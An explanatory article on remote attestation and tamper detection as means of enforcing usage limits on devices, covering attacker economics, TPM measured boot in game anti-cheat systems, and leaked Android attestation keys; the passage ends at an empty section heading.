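# Remote Attestation and Tamper Detection as Ways to Enforce Limits on Computing Devices

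## The problem of controlling a device that someone else holds

In remote attestation, a computing device sends a signed report of its identity and software to a distant party, which checks the report before deciding how far to trust the device. Tamper detection uses seals, sensors and circuits to reveal physical interference with a device or react to it. Manufacturers, employers and governments use both to enforce usage limits on devices they no longer hold. A usage limit is a rule built into the device about what it may do, where it may do it, or for whom. A console maker wants its machines to run only licensed games, an employer wants staff laptops to keep the approved operating system, and a government may want an exported chip to stay in the buyer's country.

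Militaries have long protected secrets inside equipment. According to the chapter *Tamper Resistance* in the textbook *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard before capture, and Russian one-time pads came on cellulose nitrate so that they would burn furiously. In those cases, the person holding the secret wanted to protect it. In commerce, by contrast, a satellite-TV subscriber holds a company's key at home and would often be better off if the company's rules failed. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond et al., 2005) described tamper-resistant chips as the emerging standard way to enforce policies on the use of data, with examples from pay-TV decoders to printer cartridges.

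In *Tamper Resistance - a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) treat whether an opponent can be alone with the device as the critical question. A service engineer could defeat the security module that held the keys to a bank's customers' PINs by disabling its sensors on one visit and taking the keys on the next. Banks accepted this weakness because the module sat in a watched computer room. A pay-TV subscriber, by contrast, can keep the card for as long as they like and get several more to ruin while learning how to attack it.

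### Signed reports and the parties that check them

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string. A measurement is a hash that the device takes of a piece of software or configuration before using it. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. In attestation, the private key sits inside the device and is called the attestation key. A certificate is a signed statement about someone else's public key. The manufacturer signs one for the public key that matches each device's attestation key, vouching that the attestation key exists only inside a genuine product.

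The checking party also needs to know that a report is new, so it sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the device must sign along with the report. This prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Signature schemes rely on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, but such beliefs can be wrong. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the schemes. They urged a faster move to the newer post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect.

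*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the device that reports on itself. The verifier checks the report against a policy. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send a patient's records.

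In a typical round, the verifier sends a nonce, and the device signs its measurements and the nonce with its attestation key. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. It then issues a signed result, which the relying party acts on. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. The device may also keep the result and present it to several relying parties. This reduces traffic, but if someone breaks the device open after the check, it can keep presenting the old result until that result expires. The nonce also proves only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may date from when the machine started.

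Remote attestation depends on the root of trust, the part of the device whose correct behaviour the verifier has to assume, and on the secrecy of the attestation key. A holder who extracts the key can sign a report that the device is running approved software when it is running something else. For devices such as mobile phones, Birkholz and colleagues therefore want even the owner to be unable to extract the key. The protection they describe ranges widely. A Bluetooth speaker may have only its sturdy housing. Better-protected devices have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them, and the best-protected have dedicated hardware against physical attack. None of these protections helps if the keys leak from the factory. Anderson cites Edward Snowden's disclosure that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence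 agency, broke into the card maker Gemalto's process for loading keys into its products and obtained the keys of millions of SIM cards.

Birkholz and colleagues also observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust machines on its owner's premises and distrust other people's. This is sound advice for a company guarding its own network, but a seller who wants to limit what customers do with a product cannot follow it, because the customers hold the machines the seller wants to limit.

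A valid report also doesn't show whether the reported software is any good. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that develops trusted-computing standards, argues that a software hash from a cloud service is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. Without one, the customer learns that the machine is running exactly the version the operator intended, but not what that version does.

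### Reporting and enforcing

Attestation alone does not prevent misuse. The Trusted Computing Group notes that if the verifier files its results in a log that nobody reads, the system is no more secure than before. A usage limit works only when a bad report leads to a penalty for the holder or the device itself blocks the prohibited use.

A device that fails attestation is usually denied something its holder wants. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose devices contain a machine-learning model that it wants to hide, possibly from the customers themselves. The manufacturer can ship the model encrypted and have its server release the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. A bank can likewise refuse a transaction from a device that fails.

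A policy has to treat a missing report as a failure, because whoever holds the device controls its connection and can always keep it from reporting. In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the relying party assumes by default that a device does not comply. Some early pay-TV companies instead allowed access by default. They gave each new customer a card that opened every channel, then broadcast messages to switch off the channels the customer had not paid for. Anderson writes that customers put a device between the card and the decoder to discard those messages, and could then cancel their subscriptions and keep the service.

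Treating a missing attestation report as a failure can penalise machines that have broken down without being tampered with. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in an AI data centre, one false attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be rejected. Withholding software, data or network access also works only on a holder who needs them. A computer that already has its software and data, and can work without a network, may keep running even if it fails every attestation.

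The refusal has to be built into such a machine. A common form is secure boot, a start-up process that blocks software lacking an approved signature. Anderson and colleagues describe a stricter form in the vending machines that sell credit for prepayment electricity meters. Suppliers entrust these machines to student unions and village shops. A counter in each machine stops it after it has sold a set amount of electricity, and it restarts only when it receives an encrypted message, which the distributor would typically authorise after the shopkeeper has paid. An attempt to tamper with the counter should erase the keys and leave the machine useless. The shopkeeper gains nothing by blocking messages, because the machine stops at its limit unless one arrives.

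Designs can also combine reporting with refusal. Birkholz and colleagues mention a watchdog timer in a protected chip that restarts the computer unless fresh attestation results keep arriving. All these designs depend on the hardware, and if the counter or the timer fails, a remote party may not notice.

### Resistance, evidence and response

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) classifies physical protections by what they do to an intruder. Tamper resistance, like a bank vault, makes interference slow and difficult, using steel, hard coatings or very small size. This protection can become outdated as attacks change. Thieves had recently begun hauling away whole cash machines with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles, and Weingart wondered whether the machines still counted as resistant. With resistance alone, the owner may also never discover an attack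 if the attacker works neatly and replaces what they removed.

Tamper response works like a burglar alarm. Sensors detect the intrusion and the device acts at once, usually by erasing its keys, which suits unguarded portable equipment. Tamper evidence only leaves a mark, such as white paint that bleeds red when scratched, and an inspector has to come and look for it. Weingart insisted on an audit policy that people follow, because otherwise no one sees the mark. He also recommended layering defenses. Regular inspections of a seal over a resistant case, for example, can expose an attack that takes several days before the attacker has finished.

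The best kind of tamper protection for a device held by an adversary depends largely on who can get access to it afterwards. A seal makes sense where whoever set the limit has a right to inspect the device, but it is nearly worthless on a product in the homes of anonymous customers. Tamper response needs no inspection, but a false alarm harms an honest user, so designers are tempted to make sensors less sensitive or leave them off. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard chips with a circuit that detected an abnormally slow clock, a sign that someone might be stepping through the program. The clock signal fluctuated so much when a card powered up that it caused false alarms, and the card's operating system stopped using the circuit.

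### Four kinds of physical attack

The most direct attack is to read signals as they pass between components, using probes or an interposer, a device that sits between two components and observes or alters their traffic. This can expose any secret that crosses a wire unencrypted. In one generation of pay-TV cards, a separate cryptographic chip always computed the key for the current broadcast and passed it to the main processor, which then checked whether to release it. According to Anderson, pirates bypassed this check by tapping the connection between the two chips.

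Fault injection disturbs a chip's power, clock or surroundings to cause an error that an attacker can use. A processor typically enforces a limit by making a comparison and acting on the result, and a well-timed disturbance can make it skip this check. Faults can also expose signing keys. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and chips often save time by doing the signing calculation separately for each prime. If a fault corrupts only one of these calculations, an attacker can use the faulty signature to recover both primes and then the private key. Careful programmers therefore have the chip check each signature before releasing it.

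An attacker can also measure the power a chip draws or the radio signals it emits, both of which vary with the operation in progress. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, a statistical method for recovering keys from such measurements. Every smartcard then on the market was highly vulnerable, and developing countermeasures set the industry back a couple of years. A seal does not protect against this method because the attacker never has to touch the card's internals.

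Imaging a chip under a microscope can reveal its circuit. Since 2016, when Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods automated the technique with a scanning electron microscope, it has also been able to reveal the stored data. Anderson estimates that imaging can recover the 256K memory of a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Encrypting the memory adds work for the attacker, who must then find out how the chip decrypts it.

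### Who attacks, and when it pays

In 1991 IBM engineers divided attackers into three classes, a scheme that Anderson and Kuhn adopted. Class I attackers are clever outsiders who know the system incompletely, have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than create one. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and recruit insiders.

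The grading has become dated, mainly because outsiders can now rent equipment that only organisations used to own. Skilled people are now scarcer than the machines. A focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and rebuilds connections on a chip's surface, cost several million dollars in 1996, while Anderson puts the rent at about $100 an hour.

Smartcard evaluators score attacks rather than attackers. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) assigns points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. It scores identification (finding the attack) and exploitation (carrying it out again) separately, then adds the two scores. ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a guide under the same title. A single total is convenient for a certificate, but it hides the difference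 between the two scores, which matters to anyone attacking for profit because they only have to find the attack once but must carry it out repeatedly.

Let F be the one-off cost of developing an attack, c the cost of applying it to each device, v the value of unlocking one device, and n the number of devices. The attacker gains nv and spends F + nc, so the attack pays once

n(v − c) > F.

In an invented example, F is $500,000, c is $200 and v is $3,000. The attacker nets $2,800 per device before counting F, and so first makes an overall profit with the 179th device. If c exceeds v, the attack loses money however small F is. For example, if c rises to $3,100, the attacker loses another $100 with every device opened.

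Under the same invented figures, a defender would probably do better to spend on raising c, the cost per device, than F, the one-off cost. Doubling F to $1 million moves the break-even point to 358 devices, which is little obstacle to someone with access to thousands. Raising c from $200 to $2,500 instead moves it to 1,001. Real one-off costs can also be low. Anderson reports that reverse-engineering services in China charge 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a simulator of a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates.

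Putting the same secret in every device is the easiest way to lose control of c. Pay-TV cards often shared a universal key, so one break let pirates produce large numbers of counterfeits, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can loot only that account. If each device has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the physical work for each one, and c cannot fall below the cost of that work. A defender can also make the attacker pay F again. Pay-TV operators put spare keys and algorithms in their cards and activated them by broadcast whenever pirate cards appeared, which cut off the pirates' customers until the pirates repeated the attack.

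The rule describes people who want money. Poll's *Attacking smartcards* contrasts them with hobbyists, who want fame or publicity. A hobbyist who publishes a working method in effect spares later attackers F. The rule also fits governments poorly, because v has no market price for them, and a single device, or the secret inside it, may be worth the whole cost of the attack.

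## Ordinary PCs: the Trusted Platform Module and anti-cheat checks

Almost every recent PC contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds keys and records which software the PC has started. It can be a separate chip on the motherboard (a discrete TPM) or a program running in a protected part of the main processor (a firmware TPM). The Trusted Computing Group writes the specification, now at version 2.0. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* says the industry chose TPMs because they cost less than a fully protected processor, partly because they were secured only against software attacks. The specification does not guarantee that a TPM will withstand a determined attacker with physical access to it.

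This trade-off was reasonable for a company protecting its staff's laptops from malware. Since 2025, however, several of the largest PC games have used the module to check on PC owners, some of whom will pay to defeat the check.

### Recording what the PC has started

When a PC starts, firmware on the motherboard runs first and loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module. Measured boot only keeps a record. A separate feature, secure boot, blocks unapproved software, and most PCs can do both.

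The module keeps the measurements in registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which means replacing its value according to the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. One short register can therefore record any number of steps, in order.

Suppose the firmware measures the bootloader (b), the bootloader measures the kernel (k), and the kernel measures a driver (d). Someone then replaces the bootloader with an altered version whose measurement is b′.

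| Step | Approved bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | R0 = 0 | R0 = 0 |
| Firmware measures the bootloader | R1 = H(R0 ‖ b) | R1′ = H(R0 ‖ b′) |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | R2 = H(R1 ‖ k) | R2′ = H(R1′ ‖ k) |
| Kernel measures the driver | R3 = H(R2 ‖ d) | R3′ = H(R2′ ‖ d) |

The firmware extends the register with b′ before the altered bootloader runs, so the bootloader can't prevent this. The bootloader controls the next step and could send a false measurement x in place of k. To bring the register back to R2, it would need an x for which H(R1′ ‖ x) = R2, and nobody knows how to find one for a sound hash function. Extending the register with the approved value b doesn't help either, since that produces H(R1′ ‖ b). Restarting the PC resets the register to zero, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

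The scheme depends on the firmware code that makes the first measurement, because nothing measures that code. That code is the root of trust, and an altered version could record b while starting b′. Kauer's *OSLO* described bugs of this period in systems built on such a chain, including BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. It proposed using a feature of newer processors that begins a new chain after start-up, leaving less code to trust.

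### Signing the record

The verifier sends a nonce, and the module signs it together with its register values. The PC returns this signed statement, called a quote, with a log of the individual measurements. Anyone could edit the log, so the verifier repeats the extensions listed in it and checks that they produce the signed values. It also checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements, then looks for a chain of certificates connecting the signing key to a known module maker.

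This chain begins with the endorsement key, which the module has when it leaves the factory and which its maker certifies. An endorsement key identifies one module for life, so signing every quote with it would let different services track the same PC. The module therefore generates separate attestation keys for signing. To link an attestation key to the endorsement key, a certifying service encrypts a secret so that the module will release it only if it holds both keys. If the PC returns the right secret, the service certifies the attestation key, and later verifiers don't need to see the endorsement key.

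The registers can also control access to data without a verifier. In a process called sealing, the module encrypts a secret and releases it only when the registers hold chosen values. BitLocker can protect a disk's key this way, so the disk stays locked if the PC starts with the altered bootloader. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025), a notice to players, lists login credentials among the data that sealing can tie to one PC in one state. This makes it harder for a cheater to pass off one machine as another. Sealing can also lock out an honest owner, because a legitimate firmware update changes the measurements too. BitLocker therefore gives users a recovery key.

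### Why games ask for it

Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) describes cheating as a billion-dollar market in which sellers offer subscriptions to tools that take little skill to use. Many of these tools run inside the kernel, where they can hide from the game and from ordinary programs. Anti-cheat software that also runs in the kernel can counter them, but a cheat that loads first can hide the evidence. Riot Games, which makes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*, responded by starting its Vanguard software whenever the PC starts, whether or not anyone is playing. With measured boot, an anti-cheat program can instead find out what ran at start-up even if it wasn't running then.

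Riot required TPM 2.0 and secure boot for *Valorant* players on Windows 11 before most of its rivals did. EA has required both for *Battlefield 6* since its release in October 2025. Activision told players that *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* (2025) would not run without them, and the Season 01 update (2025) extended the rule to *Warzone*. Smaller studios have followed. *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide* (Patskan, 2026) describes a game that requires both features only on its premium servers.

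*Call of Duty* uses Microsoft's Azure Attestation service as its verifier, and Activision acts on the results. The check is made outside the game's own program because that makes it harder for a tampered PC to pass, according to Call of Duty's Season 05 Reloaded update (2025). Activision has since added a milder penalty than exclusion. Under Call of Duty's Season 04 update (2026), players whose machines fail attestation see a warning and are placed in separate matchmaking pools.

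Riot's most demanding check, Pre-Check, covers more than start-up. Koskinas's *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* lists its requirements as a recent version of Windows 11, secure boot, TPM 2.0, and two further protections. One is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that controls which parts of memory a plug-in card can read. Cheaters use such cards, which can cost $6,000, to copy the game's memory to a second PC and see where their opponents are. The other is a Windows feature that uses virtualisation to stop unapproved code from running in the kernel.

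Pre-Check also relies on a new Windows report that extends a register with the hash of every driver loaded after start-up. A cheat might load a faulty driver, use it to enter the kernel, and unload it before the game starts, but the driver's hash would remain in the register. On PCs that pass, players can set Vanguard to run only while they play.

### What the published figures show

The companies' results look good but rarely isolate the effect of attestation. Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of games in the *Black Ops 7* beta were free of cheaters. PC Gamer reported Activision's claim that 97% of the cheaters it caught were banned within 30 minutes, a figure that measures speed and excludes the cheaters Activision missed. During the *Battlefield 6* beta, EA saw the share of players using secure boot rise from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of fair matches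 from 93.1% to nearly 98%. EA also removed tens of thousands of cheaters during the beta, which could account for much of the improvement.

Riot is a more useful comparison because it runs the same anti-cheat software in two games with different rules. *League of Legends* requires a TPM on Windows, as Margarita Kicevski (2026) notes in *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*, but unlike *Valorant* it doesn't require secure boot. Cheats that load before Windows are more popular in *League*, which Koskinas attributes to the missing secure boot requirement. This is plausible, but memory-reading cards are of little use in *League*, so other kinds of cheat would make up a larger share there anyway. Koskinas says that about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across both games have a cheater whom Riot eventually detects.

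Cheat makers adapted to the TPM requirement in *Battlefield 6*. EA publishes monthly figures for the game's infection rate, its estimate of the share of matches that at least one cheater affected, including suspects it cannot yet prove guilty. The rate rose from 2.39% to 4.68% in April 2026, with the TPM requirement already in place. EA switched on new detections on 12 May, and a week later the rate had fallen from a peak of 5.61% to 3.14%. According to EA_Rtas in the May *Battlefield 6* bulletin, most cheat developers then began to fake or emulate a compliant module, and the rate climbed back to 5.09%.

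The developers were exploiting an exception that EA had made for honest players. Some motherboard makers had implemented the TPM incompletely, so EA had relaxed its check to avoid shutting out their customers. The makers had fixed all the known faults by the time of the May bulletin, and EA then warned players for several weeks to install the updates before it closed the exception. According to EA's *Battlefield 6* report for June (2026), this delay let the rate rise gradually, and it ended the month at 6.59%.

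Strict enforcement began on 28 August. EA's *Battlefield 6* update for Season 4 (2026) states that 98.76% of players already complied, and that most of the other 1.24% were faking compliance or had links to bots or cheating. On the same day, EA changed its formula for the infection rate because players had been reporting skilled but innocent vehicle crews, so June's rate is not comparable with later ones.

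EA had predicted that enforcement would have "a good positive impact", but the later figures, which cover only one full month of it, show no clear gain. The match infection rate reached its August low of 2.89% on the 25th, three days before enforcement began (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). In the first full month of enforcement, the rate started at 3.51% and ended at 3.41% (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*). EA credits other new detections with holding it steady. The rate might have risen without enforcement, though, and EA has said that some of its planned detections depend on enforcement.

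### Firmware that reported a protection it lacked

In December 2025 Riot disclosed a flaw in motherboards from ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI, which Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot had discovered (The Hacker News, 2025). The boards' firmware reported to Windows that the IOMMU had been protecting memory since the beginning of start-up, but the firmware had failed to initialise it properly. A card used for cheating could exploit this gap to insert code before Windows or Vanguard had loaded. Mohamed, writing for Riot, warns that the flaw would have defeated every defence then available against such cards, including other game companies' defences.

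An attacker needs to plug a malicious card into the PC, which is hard for a remote criminal but easy for the PC's owner. SecurityWeek reported that the four makers had released corrected firmware and that several other suppliers, including Intel and AMD, were unaffected. The status of more than a dozen vendors was still unknown.

Attestation alone could not have exposed this flaw, because the affected versions were the makers' genuine firmware. Once the flaw is known, a verifier can remove those versions from its list of accepted software. Riot similarly blocked suspicious accounts and machines from *Valorant* until their owners installed the update. Mohamed concedes that Riot may block players it doesn't suspect of cheating because their PCs' configurations are too similar to those that cheaters use.

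### Owners' objections

Players object to giving a game company's software the deepest level of access to their PCs. PC Gamer's hardware writer likened this access to administrator rights "on steroids". The requirements also exclude people who have older processors or run Linux. The Czech essay *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* ("Anti-cheat is the best wall anyone has ever built around Windows"; Homola, 2026) points out that *Battlefield*, *Valorant* and *Call of Duty* do not run on the Steam Machine, Valve's $1,049 gaming PC. In Homola's view, game studios built this wall for Microsoft, and it suits Microsoft very well.

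Riot replies that Pre-Check is optional. Only about 34% of its players have every protection switched on, and about 3% lack the necessary hardware, so Riot is prepared to wait. But it already imposes hardware requirements on accounts it considers suspicious, and Koskinas reserves the right to impose them on the highest ranks and on unusual devices. EA has listed the virtualisation features among *Battlefield 6*'s requirements since launch, but by late August it had not enforced them and was considering doing so only for suspicious players, ranked matches or tournaments.

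Epic has responded with a new version of Easy Anti-Cheat for Linux, announced in October 2026, which it will test first in *Fortnite*. This version has no kernel driver of its own. It relies on protections that Linux already has and uses attestation to confirm that they are on. This answers part of the complaint about deep access. But the kernel must be signed by an organisation on Epic's list, so people who compile their own kernels still cannot play. Epic wants to make the list open source and invites contributions. It will not accept unsigned kernels, because a modified kernel can feed false data to the anti-cheat software. Better engineering is unlikely to resolve this conflict, because the game company needs to restrict the owner's freedom to change the system.

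The practice is spreading beyond games. In November 2026 Microsoft announced Windows baseline protection, which reduces a PC's security settings to a single pass-or-fail result that applications can read. *Windows 11 Will Soon Grade Your PC's Security* (Fowler, 2026) lists Adobe and the game launcher Battle.net among the first to use it, and warns people who have switched off a protection to get an old driver working. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the wider release.

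### A genuine module in the wrong machine

The certificate for an endorsement key proves that the key belongs to a genuine module, but not which computer contains that module. Parno identified the resulting weakness in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. In Parno's example, a user wants to check a PC that carries hidden malware. The malware forwards the challenge to a clean machine that the attacker controls, and that machine's module returns a quote. The quote has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and approved register values, but it describes a different computer from the one the user wants to check.

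Parno set out the problem in formal logic, with six axioms about people, computers and modules. Together they lead to a contradiction, in which the user's computer is both trusted and untrusted. The fault lies in the axiom

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c),

which means that if computer c claims to contain module t, then it does. The user has to accept this claim from the very machine under suspicion.

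Timing the reply does not reliably reveal the extra delay from a distant module. Modules of the time needed half a second or more to sign, with wide variation, and a signal at the speed of light could circle the Earth about four times while an average module computed one signature. Disconnecting the PC from the network also fails, because an attacker who holds a module can extract its private key and give it to the malware. Parno considered replacing the faulty axiom with a dedicated port directly to the module, or with a barcode on the case that identifies the module, but found none of the options feasible at the time entirely satisfactory.

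These remedies also assume an honest user at the machine. A game company can't rely on that, because the player who might cheat controls the PC, its ports and its case. An employer is in a better position because it can record each laptop's endorsement key before giving the laptop to an employee, then reject quotes from any other module.

The day after Epic's announcement, Garrett (2026), a Linux security developer, argued in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* that the new system has this same weakness. Garrett estimated that the hardware for a bypass would cost a cheater about $20, and concluded that remote attestation on PCs works poorly wherever nobody can tie a particular module to a particular machine, which in practice means almost everywhere outside companies. On some discrete modules, a person with access to the board can also clear the registers while the PC keeps running,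 which removes the assumption behind the altered bootloader example.

Garrett acknowledges that the system may still be good enough in practice. If Epic catches a cheater by other means, it can ban the endorsement key, and the cheater has to buy another module. The module then serves mainly as an identity that costs money to replace. Riot already uses it this way and has tried to make replacement more expensive. According to Koskinas, swapping a plug-in module takes only $5 and ten minutes, so Riot accepts only firmware modules from restricted accounts, and a banned player must replace the whole processor. A cheater could still relay challenges to a second PC with a firmware module, but that PC costs far more than $5. Selling this service to many players would also be risky, since a company that collects endorsement keys could notice that they were all using the same one.

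### Exposed wires and faulty processors

The choice between discrete and firmware modules also affects how an attacker can reach their secrets. A discrete module exchanges data with the processor over wires on the motherboard, where an interposer, a device inserted into the connection, can alter measurements before they reach the registers. NCC Group, a security company, also found that many drivers for these modules mishandled malformed data. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker compromise the trusted start-up of many PCs. An attacker can also read a disk key from these wires as the module releases it. Software can prevent this by encrypting the traffic, which TPM 2.0 supports.

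A firmware module has no such wires, but it is vulnerable to flaws in the processor it runs on. *faulTPM* (2023) describes an attack on AMD's firmware modules, which run on a secure processor inside the main chip. The researchers disturbed the supply voltage to extract a secret unique to each chip. They could then recover the module's entire internal state by reading the motherboard's firmware storage. Eavesdropping on a discrete module reveals much less. They used the attack to defeat BitLocker on PCs where the module alone protected the disk key. The attack must be repeated for each chip, but a thief with one valuable laptop or a cheater with one PC has only one chip to attack.

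The researchers reported the flaw to AMD and Microsoft. They found that BitLocker withstood the attack if the owner had set a strong PIN, because the disk key then depended on the PIN as well as the module. A PIN protects an owner against a thief, but it cannot help a game company guard against cheating by the owner, who knows the PIN.

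## Android phones: attestation at scale and leaked keys

A PC owner can replace a plug-in security module for $5, but an Android phone's attestation key sits in hardware that the owner cannot easily replace. Google vouches for the key and approves the phone's original operating system, so a bank or game company can check phones from many manufacturers in the same way. These companies usually limit an app, or part of it, to phones with an unmodified system and a locked bootloader, which starts only software with an approved signature. This limit has failed mainly because some manufacturers let attestation keys leak, and people have used the leaked keys to vouch for modified phones.

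### What the phone signs

Android phones keep sensitive keys either in a TEE or in a more strongly isolated security chip. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* specifies how this hardware attests to its keys and the phone's state. For example, a bank's server sends a nonce to the bank's app, which asks the hardware to create a new key pair. The hardware uses its attestation key to sign a certificate containing the new public key, the nonce and a description of the phone's state. Further certificates link the attestation key to a root certificate that Google publishes. The server checks the certificates, the nonce and the phone's state much as a verifier checks a quote from a PC. The app can sign later requests with the new private key, which stays in the hardware.

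The certificate gives the phone's boot state as one of four colours. Green means the phone verified the whole system with the manufacturer's key at start-up. Yellow means the bootloader is locked but the phone verified the system with a key installed by the owner. Orange means the bootloader is unlocked and anyone holding the phone can change the system. Red means verification failed. The certificate also contains a hash of the verification key and the dates of the latest security patches.

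Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers to check certificates on a server, because a compromised phone could approve itself. It also explains that the root certificate matters because phones that launched with versions before Android 7 can produce certificates in the same format but sign them with a key in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge them.

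### The verdict that apps receive

Few apps request these certificates directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of key storage in Android apps, found that apps requested them for only 0.98% of the keys they created. Google offers a simpler service, Play Integrity, which collects evidence from the phone and sends the developer a signed verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels:

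| Verdict | What it requires on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with key attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system |
| Strong | The device verdict, plus security updates from the past year |

The developer decides what to do with the result. A bank might ask for extra proof of identity, and a game company might put less trusted phones on a separate server.

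Many app developers do not request attestation at all. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 apps for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in 89.7% of banking apps. Three-quarters of the banking apps with a reference mentioned only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. The sample included apps last updated years earlier and counted a tiny bank's app the same as a national bank's, so the share of customers who face a check may be much higher than these figures suggest.

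### One key for 100,000 phones

If each phone had its own permanent attestation key, the key could be used to track the phone, as a PC's endorsement key can. The Android Open Source Project's Compatibility Definition therefore requires manufacturers to share each key among many devices. Unplugged's *Keys and credentials* reproduces the rule and gives 100,000 phones of one model as an acceptable batch.

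Sharing a key across a batch of phones protects privacy but makes a leaked key more disruptive to revoke. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million phones of one model, one key leaks, and 500 people use it on modified phones. If Google revokes the key, every phone in the batch also fails attestation. The table compares three batch sizes, assuming that everyone in the batch is innocent. It gives the privacy loss in bits, each of which halves the number of phones that a certificate could have come from. For a batch of B phones, the key reveals log₂(1,000,000/B) bits, and about 20 bits single out one phone in a million.

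| Phones sharing a key | Bits revealed | Innocent phones that fail | Innocent phones per modified phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 | 0.002 |

Sharing each key among fewer phones makes misuse of a leaked key easier to notice. A key that belongs to one phone and turns up on 500 is plainly stolen, whereas 500 extra phones are hard to spot among 100,000 that share a key. However few phones share the key, an attacker who has it can still use it to make any number of modified phones pass attestation until somebody revokes it.

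Google's revocation policy takes this harm to owners into account. Google considers the number of affected phones when deciding how soon to revoke a key, and it usually waits if those phones can securely receive new keys.

### How the keys got out

Manufacturers load attestation keys and their certificates onto phones in a package called a keybox. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, many manufacturers encrypted each keybox for one phone, so a copy was useless elsewhere. But development tools commonly accept unencrypted keyboxes for testing, and keys can leak if a manufacturer or supplier uses one of these in phones for sale. Google forbids this but has no practical way to test for it automatically in every case, so it relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) also describes manufacturers publishing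 the means to decrypt keys in their own firmware.

The damage from leaked keys depends on whom the check is meant to stop. A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys are a poor tool for spreading banking malware, since criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who modify their own phones. Leaks therefore do little harm to a bank that wants to protect honest customers from malware, but they remove most of the check's benefit for a game company that wants to restrict the phone's owner. Banks are more exposed when the fraudster owns the phone. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026), a security vendor's bulletin, reports that fraudsters use leaked keys to get through remote identity checks.

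### Finding and revoking leaked keys

In September 2019 Google launched a single public list of attestation keys that services should no longer trust. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that the previous system, which put the address of a revocation list in each certificate, was too inflexible. The new list distinguishes permanent revocation from temporary suspension and gives a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Google looks for leaked keys by analysing attestation data and searching public sites, and takes reports from researchers.

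Neither Google nor A-SIT Plus says how many keys have been revoked so far. Counting the entries on the revocation list would not show how many phones are affected, since one entry may cover 100,000 phones or just one. It also would not show what proportion of keys have leaked, because the list omits valid keys and Google can remove entries once their certificates expire.

Estimates of how quickly leaked keys are caught vary, partly because they start from different moments. Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys often last from a few days to a couple of weeks. Licel claims to spot maliciously used keys two months earlier on average, but it sells this information and publishes no data to support the figure. These accounts could all be true if Google quickly catches keys that circulate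 widely and takes longer to find those that a few people use quietly. A-SIT Plus is nevertheless sceptical of sellers who promise keys that will work for months or years, and considers many offers scams.

### Replacing factory keys

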